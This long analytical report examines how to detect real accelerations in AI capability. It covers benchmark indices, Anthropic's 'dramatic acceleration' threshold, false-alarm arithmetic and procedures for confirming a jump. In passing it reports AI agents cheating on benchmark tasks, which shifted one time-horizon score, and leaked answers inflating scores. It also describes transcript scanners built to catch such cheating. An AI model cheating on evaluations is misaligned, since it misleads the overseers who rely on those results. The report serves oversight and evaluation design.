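A change in how often a company releases models can also create a bend. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year. If the company releases a model every six months, the public frontier is on average three months, or 3 points, behind the internal one. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. The public frontier gains an extra 2.5 points during the switch, although internal progress is no faster. Periods with many releases also have more influence on a fitted line. Epoch AI therefore repeated its April analysis with daily values filled in between record-setting releases, and with only the main numbered models of three developers, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

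A single company may accelerate while the field does not, for example because it is catching up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index when it came out in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026. Between those two releases, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of 23 points a year and the frontier at 17.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on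 how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are below the confidence interval, which doesn't account for the analyst's choices.

The choice of models also matters within a single company. Anthropic's own figure, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that the public models alone could be explained by a one-off step at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Few outsiders can check that because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

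An analyst who adds unreleased models to a trend has to date them the same way as the old ones. If the old models are dated by release and the new ones by the end of training, the newest points move earlier and the line gets steeper. On a trend of 15 points a year, dating a model two months earlier raises it 2.5 points relative to the trend line.

Finally, the estimated slope can depend on which benchmarks enter the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The median annual improvement was 0.54 units, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that a single slope is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, but it doesn't show the same for a ratio of two slopes, because old and new models are mostly placed by different benchmarks. If the first slope were estimated at 0.43 and the second at 0.64, the ratio would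 be about 1.5 even if the real pace had not changed.

The paper describes two further problems. An index that uses average scores counts a benchmark twice if someone splits it in half, even though the questions are the same. The newest benchmarks also tend to look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. The latest model on the chart may therefore get too high an index value if it does unexpectedly well on one of them, until other models' results correct the difficulty estimate.

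Developers' efforts to do well on particular benchmarks seem to have had a smaller effect. The researchers estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks that they don't. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Indices limited to one field show directly how the choice of benchmarks affects the result. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's capability from only one field's benchmarks, such as those for mathematics or software. A single-field index can show an acceleration that the general one averages away, but an analyst who checks several and reports the steepest has chosen the benchmarks after seeing the results.

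## How often a trigger may be wrong

Anyone who writes a capability trigger has to decide how often it may be wrong, because actions taken on a false alarm can be hard to undo. A company that delays a model, or a government that warns a rival, can't reverse that step as easily as an analyst can withdraw a claim that a trend has changed. The acceptable error rate depends on how rare real jumps are and on how much harm false alarms and missed jumps would do.

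### Triggers that depend on a change

Anthropic has already tied obligations to a change of pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in effect since July, Anthropic's models meet its threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four parts:

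- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That rate is also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

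Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If training computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, their combined growth is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would be a much easier condition to meet. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, while the company's benchmark scores were rising only about twice as fast as before.

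The definition combines several standards of proof ("observe or expect", "plausible", "seems likely") and names no benchmark or error rate. Anthropic has changed it twice since February. In April it clarified the text, explaining that the February wording could have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). In July it ruled out the case in which AI only keeps an otherwise slowing pace constant, and noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

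By the autumn the estimates were too close to a doubling to show whether the threshold had been crossed. METR estimated 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval that extended above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version of the risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, interpreted METR's later findings as showing that it had been.

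On 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that, according to the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, this model does not meet it. Both statements can be true because the policy allows for expectations, but outsiders cannot calculate a false-alarm rate for an expectation.

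Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a rule that an outsider could apply. They looked for a condition that would fit the wording of three companies. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, and Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Their rule fires when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months:

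r = (C_new − C_old)/(t_new − t_old), and the trigger fires if r/r₀ ≥ 5 and t_new − t_old ≥ 3 months

C is the model's value on a capability index, t is its release date and r₀ is the slope of the company's earlier trend. If the last two models appeared less than three months apart, the analyst compares the newer one with an earlier model instead. The baseline period has to stay fixed, because a baseline that moved with the data would rise along with a steady acceleration, and the trigger might never fire. By this rule, Claude Mythos Preview measured 2.66 times the baseline, well below five.

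Three months at five times the usual pace produce 15 months of progress, 12 more than the trend. A year at double the pace also produces 12 extra months, so Anthropic's threshold and the proposed one can describe the same amount of extra progress. But their errors are very different. Suppose the trend is 15 index points a year and the measured gain between two models has an error of 2 points, as in the earlier example of two releases.

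| Rule | Chance of firing if the pace is unchanged | If it has doubled | If it is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the trend over three months | 3% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Twice the trend over a year | nearly 0 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Five times the trend over three months | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 50% |

The five-times rule hardly ever gives a false alarm, but it would also miss a doubling of the pace. Any rule catches only half of the accelerations that exactly match its threshold, so to catch a true doubling 80% of the time, the threshold must be below 2. If the error is as large as METR's interval implies, it would be about 1.75.

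These figures are based on the assumptions that the old trend is known exactly and that companies don't manipulate release dates. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. A gain of 20 points in three months is 5.3 times a trend of 15 points a year. If the company waits one more month, the same gain is four times the trend and the trigger doesn't fire.

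Their rule also drops Anthropic's condition that AI plausibly caused the acceleration. They argue that faster progress, whatever its cause, makes other risks grow faster and so may justify extra safety measures. Dropping the condition makes the rule easier to check, but the rule would then treat a surge in spending on computers the same as models that improve their successors.

No law appears to use a trigger of either kind. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues describe them, define catastrophic risk by harm, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. No treaty in force has a change-based trigger, and proposals for new treaties have tended to limit computing power instead. According to public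 descriptions, the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is for incidents.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a government watches ten benchmarks and developers release 12 frontier models a year. That makes 120 tests a year, so with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the government should expect six false alarms a year.

Suppose also that a real jump happens once every two years, shows up on one of the benchmarks and is caught 80% of the time. The government then gets 0.4 real alarms a year along with the six false ones, so only about 6% of its alarms are real. Most are false, even though the test is right 95% of the time when there is no jump, because nearly all of the tests have no jump to detect.

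The expected number of false alarms is six a year whether or not the benchmarks err independently. If their errors are independent, about 40% of releases, or nearly five a year, will set off at least one. If a model that scores too high by luck on one benchmark tends to do so on others, fewer releases will set off false alarms, but each of those will set off more. This is more dangerous, because several alarms for one model look like confirmation.

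A stricter test helps, at a price.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Real jumps caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-alarm rate | 6 | 0.40 | 6% |
| 0.5% false-alarm rate, same items | 0.6 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 5% rate, then a second independent test at 5% | 0.3 | 0.32 | 52% |

At the 0.5% false-alarm rate, the test catches only about half of the jumps of a size it used to catch 80% of the time. Adding a second test on fresh items produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer jumps, because it provides new evidence. Only the models that fail the first test need the second, so it adds about six tests a year to the original 120.

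Another option is to trigger only when at least three of the ten benchmarks jump together. If their errors were independent, a false alarm would then occur about once every seven years. The rule would still catch a jump that affected five benchmarks about 95% of the time, but it would catch a jump confined to one benchmark only about 6% of the time, so it is poorly suited to detecting a single dangerous skill. Independence is also doubtful, because a looser harness can raise all ten scores at once and cause a false alarm.

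### What each mistake costs

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. People leave a building when the fire bell rings, although most such alarms are false, because they could die if they stayed and leaving takes only a few minutes.

Let π be the probability, before the test, that a given result reflects a real jump. The likelihood ratio L says how many times more probable the observed result is if there was a jump than if there was none. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are

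odds of a real jump = L × π/(1 − π)

Now let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real jump. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when the probability of a jump times M exceeds the probability of no jump times F. That is the same as saying that the odds of a real jump exceed F/M. Putting the two together gives the rule:

act if L > ((1 − π)/π) × (F/M)

With 120 tests a year and a jump on one benchmark every two years, π is 1/240 and (1 − π)/π is 239. The threshold then depends on how much worse a missed jump is than a false alarm.

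| A missed jump costs | Likelihood ratio needed to act |
|---|---|
| the same as a false alarm | 239 |
| 10 times as much | 24 |
| 100 times as much | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.24 |

A likelihood ratio of 2.4 is weak evidence, raising the probability of a jump only from 1 in 240 to about 1%. Five heads in a row give a similar ratio, 2.5, for a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Even the two-piece trend fit, despite its many false alarms, could clear the bar, since its alarms are up to 2.6 times as likely when the pace has really changed. In the last row the bar is below 1, so the step is worth taking at every release, whatever the scores are.

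How much harm a false alarm does depends on what someone must do in response. If a company must rerun the benchmark on new items, a false alarm takes some computing time and a few days' work, and treating a missed jump as 100 times as bad is easy to defend. If a government must warn a rival, a false alarm makes the rival less likely to believe a later, true warning. There, if a missed jump is only twice as bad as a false warning, the bar is about 120.

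A significant result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. That is above the 2.4 needed for a rerun but far below the 120 needed for a warning. If a second, independent test is also significant, the ratios multiply to 256, which is enough for the warning too. The two steps need separate thresholds. If 2.4 applied to both, the government would send its rival several false warnings a year, and if 120 applied to both, a single significant result would not justify a rerun.

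Multiplying the two tests' false-positive rates is not valid if the same flaw, such as a leaked answer or a more generous harness, can produce both results. The confirming test has to avoid the flaws that could have affected the first.

A small first step is also worth slightly less than the calculation assumes, because it prevents harm only if the later step succeeds. If confirmation catches 80% of real jumps, skipping the first step loses 80 units on average instead of 100, and the bar rises from 2.4 to 3, which hardly changes the conclusion.

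Anthropic's policy has some of this structure. Once the threshold is met, the company plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models systematically for misalignment, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. But both the plans and the delay depend on the same threshold. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences, as the cost rule recommends.

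### Error standards in other alarm systems

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with explicit error rates for decades. Its inspectors check whether a country has diverted nuclear material, partly by comparing the amount recorded in a plant's books with the amount they measure there. The IAEA usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies its inspectors have to investigate. It aims for a detection probability between 20%, which it calls low, and 90%, which it calls high, depending on the material and the circumstances.

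The arithmetic is the same as for benchmarks. If the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material has a standard error of s, an alarm at 1.64s gives a 5% false-alarm rate, and a loss must reach about 2.9s to have a 90% chance of being detected. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. To detect a loss of that size with these error rates, s can be at most 2.7 kilograms. At a large plant where s is 8 kilograms, the smallest loss that inspectors would detect 90% of the time is 23 kilograms, nearly three times the amount that might be enough for a bomb. Agreeing on error rates therefore doesn't ensure that measurements are precise enough to achieve them. An alarm at this stage leads to an investigation, and the IAEA doesn't accuse a country based on one discrepancy.

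Monitoring for nuclear tests has no single agreed error rate. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of about 300 stations. Its data centre in Vienna automatically screens out clearly natural events, such as earthquakes deeper than anyone could have drilled, and leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. On-site inspections are expensive, and under the treaty, which has not entered into force, each would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council.

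The closest analogue to a trigger for capability jumps is the World Health Organization's (WHO) rule for reporting disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has to assess an outbreak by four questions: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel and trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country has to notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. "Unusual or unexpected" amounts to a departure from trend, as when a disease appears in the wrong season or place. The regulations set no numerical threshold for it. None is needed, partly because being unexpected is not enough to require notification, and partly because the notice goes to an agency that can investigate before any country closes its border.

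Other industries set numerical limits on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard, under which the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits specify how much danger is tolerable, not how often an alarm may be wrong. They help with M in the cost rule but don't provide π or L.

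Each of these systems has a way to check for errors that capability measurement lacks. An inspector who doubts a measurement can weigh the plutonium again, and knows beforehand that an honest plant should have none missing. The expected capability of an ordinary new model is a forecast, and analysts disagree about it. Seismologists have records of more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions and a vast number of earthquakes, so they can measure how often their methods confuse the two. Epidemiologists in a neighbouring country can often sample the same virus, but nobody outside an AI company can test its unreleased model without the company's permission.

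### The case against a numerical standard

The cost rule needs a value for π, and there have been too few jumps to estimate one. Suppose analysts agreed that there had been two real jumps in four years, which fits the assumption of one every two years. If jumps arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one jump in 16 years to nearly two a year. That range puts the bar for the cheap step anywhere from 0.65 to 20, and the bar for the warning to a rival from about 33 to 990 if missing a jump is twice as bad as a false alarm. Analysts don't agree on the count, since whether progress jumped in 2024 depends on the line they compare it with.

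This uncertainty matters more for issuing a warning than for ordering a rerun. A single significant result has a ratio of 16, which is enough to justify a rerun over most of the range. Two independent significant results have a ratio of 256, which may or may not be enough to justify a warning, and statistics alone can't settle that question. The figure of 100 to 1, or 2 to 1, also reflects a political judgement about how bad a missed jump would be, and two governments are unlikely to make the same judgement.

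Koessler and colleagues raise similar doubts about numerical limits on risk, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a limit may create an incentive to produce artificially low ones. They recommend that such limits inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Any trigger with a fixed threshold has the same incentive problem, including one based on capability. A developer who knows the threshold can choose the benchmark, the harness or the release date to stay below it.

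In 2024 Anthropic stopped prescribing its evaluations in advance, arguing that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative, and that its most accurate tests change frequently. Relying on judgement has also had problems. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the weight the company had put on a staff survey, given the survey's sample size and question framing.

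A fixed number would at least have given METR something to check, but only if it had the data, which the developer controls. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's assessment harder to verify. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and it would be a stronger one for withholding the details from a foreign government.

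Zinner notes that METR could not discuss some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's November determination relies on forecasts of this kind, so the public can't check it, and a numerical standard would not have changed that.

Outside review is the obvious remedy. Anthropic has committed to at least one full external review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the redactions are significant. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its own officers and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are significant. In a full review, reviewers see everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold or what it must protect to keep its legal rights, and they may publish their disagreements. METR's review in the autumn went ahead before Anthropic had declared the threshold met, so a company can invite scrutiny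 early.

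## A procedure for confirming a jump

An outside reviewer can do little with an alarm unless everyone has agreed beforehand which checks follow it. Official guidance doesn't yet specify those checks. The US standards agency NIST describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026. The most relevant finished guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union published in July 2026. It covers how to choose and run an existing benchmark, but not how to interpret the results or test models that work with tools over many steps, and a capability trigger needs both.

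A workable procedure therefore has to combine published recommendations with steps that follow from the known sources of error.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the score, trend, harness and alarm limit before the release | Choosing the comparison that gives the desired verdict |
| 2. Replay the rule on past releases and on simulated jumps | Trusting a rule whose error rates nobody knows |
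| 3. Rerun the earlier model in the same harness | A changed test set-up |
| 4. Compare the two models item by item | Luck in the choice of items |
| 5. Report a graded score beside the all-or-nothing one | A steep rise that comes from the scoring rule |
| 6. Repeat on private or new items and read the transcripts | Leaked answers, cheating and lucky records |
| 7. Check that the test has room at the top | Saturation and faulty items |
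| 8. Drop each benchmark in turn | A trend that bends because of one benchmark |

### Fixing the rule before the release

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends writing down the smallest gain that would change the decision before any results arrive, so that nobody can redefine success to fit the gain they observe. In an example from her own work, one set-up of a coding agent scored 0.054 higher than another on a group of tasks because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. When she ran each set-up three times, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared.

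A trigger's written rule has to specify the benchmark or index, the models and dates that define the trend, the harness, the number of attempts and the limit. It also has to specify whether a cheating attempt counts as a failure, since that choice alone moved GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

The model version and the grading can also differ between results. Epoch AI lists two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April, so a result for the first is a poor guide to the second. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described a change to one benchmark's grading that the published runs did not yet include.

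If the trigger covers several benchmarks, the rule must specify how to combine them. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for losses of accuracy, which a tester can reverse to detect gains. The pooled test treats all the items as one large benchmark and works best when a change is spread over many tasks. The "max drop" test uses the benchmark with the clearest change and corrects for having picked it, which suits a jump in one skill. Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' separate results and does reasonably well in both cases. A tester who raises an alarm when any of the three is significant at the 5% level may have a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. Running each test at about 1.7% keeps the overall rate to 5% or less.

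### Learning how often the rule is wrong

The easiest way to find out how a rule behaves is to apply it to past releases. Anthropic did this with its capability index when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. For each past release date, it refitted the index using only the data available at that time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. Refitting matters because later results change the old scores, so a test on the revised scores would use information that was not available at the time.

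There have been too few frontier releases for a replay to establish a low false-alarm rate. Epoch AI's data of September 2026 include 23 record-setting models from GPT-4 onwards. Even if a rule fired on none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5%, also at 95% confidence, would take 59 releases without an alarm. Nobody knows for certain which past releases were real jumps. If the rule fires at o1, for example, whether that counts as a false alarm depends on which trend line the analyst believes.

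A replay gives even less information about power, because measuring power requires jumps of known size, which simulation can supply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulation this way for changes of pace and found the 38% false-alarm rate that makes its two-piece fit unsuitable as proof. No source in this field seems to recommend doing this for a complete trigger rule, but it is a small extension. The tester takes the real table of scores, raises one model's capability by a known amount, generates new scores with realistic noise and applies the frozen rule. Suppose the rule fires when a model is more than 5 index points above the trend and the measurement error is 2 points.

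| True distance above the trend | Chance that the rule fires |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6% |
| 3 points | 16% |
| 5 points | 50% |
| 8 points | 93% |

On a trend of 15 points a year, this rule would miss most jumps worth two or three months of progress and catch most of those worth six months. The people setting the rule may accept that, but they should know it before they promise anything. Besides noise, they should simulate faults, such as a few scores that are too high because the tester switched to a more generous harness.

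### A forecasting design with frozen rules

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested an alarm meant to predict, during training, when a small language model would learn induction, the copying of earlier patterns that induction heads make possible. Howe trained models specifically to measure the alarm's error rates, including some that could never learn induction.

Howe uses an absolute criterion, under which a model has the ability once its advantage on repeated sequences reaches 2 nats (a unit of loss) at two checks in a row. An earlier definition, which set the threshold at half of each run's own maximum, failed twice. A single late outlier can raise that maximum and change when the event is recorded. A trigger that defined a jump relative to the best score so far would have the same weakness.

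The forecaster sees only the training record so far and may raise one alarm per run. Howe chose the thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on others. Howe allowed alarms on at most 5% of the runs that never acquired the ability, and required at least five such runs in each set.

The main experiment used 45 small models trained on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seed. Another ten were trained on text without any repetition, where induction doesn't help prediction, and five had a single layer, which is too few for induction. The alarm went off when a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, became strong enough. In the thirty normal runs this happened a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the way back through training. It never happened in the other fifteen runs. An alarm based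 on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then froze the rule, including the predicted interval for the event, published it in a code repository and trained new models. All ten events fell inside the interval with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and nine of ten did with a different artificial language. The six new blocked runs produced no false alarms.

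Howe tried to break the rule by designing a language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. A stricter alarm, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, went off in none of them. The fixed interval between alarm and event also failed, because halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the gap. Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, froze the new rule, and found that all five new events fell inside the interval.

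Across all the experiments, the correct form of the alarm produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%, so it does not demonstrate that the rate is within Howe's 5% cap. The experiments are also the work of one author, on one ability, with models small enough to train on a single graphics card. Howe checked public models from the Pythia and OLMo families too, none larger than about a billion parameters, and the early component came before the ability in all of them. But each public configuration has only one training run, which is not enough to test whether the forecasts work run by run.

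Howe calls the use of forecasting on frontier models "not established", for good reasons. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities, frontier developers have one run per model and no blocked runs, and a new training recipe can invalidate the calibration. In Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, the forecaster that best controlled false alarms failed worst when the recipe changed. The purpose also differs, because Howe predicts when an event will happen within one training run, while a capability trigger compares finished models.

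The discipline carries over to capability triggers. A trigger's designers can define its event in absolute terms, cap its false alarms, freeze its rules before the next release and test them on cases where the right answer is "no jump". Frontier developers can easily create such cases by testing the same old model twice under two names, so that any alarm is false.

### Checks after a high score

When a new model exceeds the limit, the tester reruns the earlier model in the same harness. The International Network recommends always keeping the scoring criteria and graders the same, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the goal is to measure the most each model can do. For a claim about the trend, the prompts and settings should stay the same too, and a second pair of runs with the best available harness can measure the most each model can do. This procedure requires developers to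 keep old models in working order, but no source seems to include that requirement.

The rerun also shows how much the scores move when nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues found that repeating an identical run of one model changed whether 1.3% of its answers were marked correct. Changing the hardware or the software that serves the model raised this to 2.4–2.8%. Answers newly marked correct nearly offset those newly marked incorrect, so the overall score on 25,282 questions moved by at most 0.14 points, though the score on one of the smaller benchmarks moved by 0.53 points.

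The next step is a paired comparison of the two models on the same items, which removes much of the luck in the choice of items. To shorten tests of compressed models, Kübler and colleagues removed the 5,604 of 12,032 questions that a model had either always passed or always failed in ten runs. A test for jumps has to keep those questions, because a stronger new model may solve exactly the ones its predecessor always failed. A paired result on fixed items only describes those items, so a tester who wants to generalise can use the statistical models in NIST's report AI 800-3. These estimate accuracy on a wider population of similar items, along with item difficulty and the sources of variance. NIST tried them on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

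The graded score goes in the same table as the all-or-nothing score. If the graded score is on its trend line and the all-or-nothing score has jumped, the scoring rule explains the jump, though the jump may still matter for safety.

The tester then repeats the comparison on items that played no part in raising the alarm. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measures the value of this kind of check for ordinary prediction models, many of them medical. The usual practice is to accept an update if it scores better on the same data used to choose it. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of updates accepted that way were no better than the old model on data held back from the start. Sunaryono's alternative chooses the update on one part of the data, judges it on another, and accepts it only if the lower end of the estimated gain exceeds a fixed margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. Among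 accepted gains of up to half a point, 38% to 64% were false, compared with at most 4% of those above two points. These percentages won't transfer to language models, but a model that sets off an alarm has also been selected for its high score.

Private test items guard against leaks as well as luck, and the International Network recommends them for that reason. An official source of such items may become available. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started testing models on data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

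New items don't prevent cheating, so somebody has to read transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, worked out how many. If a share r of transcripts contains a violation and a reader notices a share s of the violations, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − r × s)^n

Human readers who notice 80% of violations can rule out a violation rate of 5% or more after about 75 clean transcripts. With an automatic scanner that catches 50%, it takes about 120. Mohl and colleagues built scanners from language models. One caught 70% of the leaked answers that people had confirmed, another caught 42%, and the weakest caught 17% of tool failures. A tester whose scanner catches only 17% of violations would need about 350 clean transcripts. The scanners also flagged many harmless transcripts, so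 people have to check the flags.

Ruling out a 5% leak rate isn't enough for a trigger, because leaks on 5% of the items can add 5 points to the score, as much as many of the jumps in question. Starting with the transcripts of items where the two models differ helps more than reading a larger sample, because the paired comparison depends only on those items. In the earlier example, the new model alone solved 35 items and the old model alone solved 10. If 20 of the 35 successes relied on leaked answers, and the new model failed those items once the tester closed the leak, the split would be 15 to 10, which could easily arise by chance.

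The tester also has to check that the benchmark can still measure a gain. The International Network tells evaluators of frontier models to watch for saturated tests. One way to check is to work out, before the release, what score a model with the smallest jump of interest would get. If that score is 98% and the current best model scores 95%, the test can neither confirm the jump nor rule it out, and the tester should say so instead of reporting no jump.

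If the alarm came from an index, the last check is whether it still occurs when each benchmark is left out in turn. Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks from its index, and separately refitted it 100 times on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks. Removing whole families is the stricter check. If five programming benchmarks share the same leaked projects, a random 80% selection will leave out all five only about once in 3,000 tries. A jump that disappears without one family isn't necessarily spurious, since the model may have improved sharply in programming alone. In that case, the notice should describe a jump in programming rather than a general one.

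### Tasks that no average may hide

Every check so far favours smooth, averaged measures, which can hide the one ability that matters. A trigger therefore also needs a short list of tasks where even one complete success is important, and their results should be kept out of any average. This is an inference from the cases in earlier sections, not a published rule. The simulated network with 32 steps is the obvious template for such a task. *How good is Mythos?* counts it as completed if at least one attempt in ten gets through all the steps.

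One verified success on one of these tasks proves that the model can do it, so confirmation doesn't require a significance test. The tester still has to check that the success was genuine by reading the transcript, closing any leak and looking for faults in the task. To call the success a jump, the tester also has to give the old model as many attempts as the new one. A model that finishes a task 3% of the time will fail all of ten attempts about three times in four, but will fail all of a hundred only about 5% of the time.

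The list has to be short enough for staff to examine each success closely. It also has to be stable. A developer may add tasks at any time, but should remove one only after running old and new models on its replacement.

### What two stages gain

For scores that need a statistical test, screening and confirmation can use different thresholds. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 120 screenings a year in the earlier example raise six false alarms. A second, independent test with a 1% false-alarm rate would reduce these to 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years.

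If, as before, a real jump happens every two years and each stage has 80% power, 84% of confirmed alarms are real with the stricter limit at the second stage, compared with 52% when both stages use the 5% limit. To keep 80% power under the stricter limit, the confirming test needs about 1.5 times as many items as the screening test. Most of the confirming work goes to the six false alarms, since only two real jumps reach the second stage in five years.

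The figure of 0.06 depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently, and in practice they often share something.

| What the two tests share | False alarms a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 |
| The same items, with item luck causing three-quarters of the variance | about 0.7 |
| A flaw that causes one in ten of the first alarms | about 0.65 |

In the second row, a new model that was lucky with the items on the first test is lucky with them again, so about one false alarm in eight passes the second test instead of one in a hundred. In the third row, the flaw might be a looser memory limit or a faulty grader. Of the six false alarms a year, 0.6 come from that flaw and always pass the second test, however strict it is. The others add little to the total. Someone who calculated 0.06 false warnings a year would expect one every 17 years but get one about every 18 months.

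The confirming test needs new items, a separately built harness in which both models run, and preferably different staff. But the original and confirming tests usually rely on the same trend line. If that line is too flat, an ordinary model will exceed it in both tests, and retesting will not reveal the mistake.

### Delay and the plea of artifact

Six confirmations a year, each on new items, will take time as well as money, and a dangerous model might spread in the meantime. Epoch AI's record-setting models appeared 53 days apart on average, so a confirmation that takes two months may end after the next record. Only the expensive step has to wait for confirmation, though. By the cost rule, a rerun or a temporary restriction on access is worth starting after the first alarm, because it is easy to undo.

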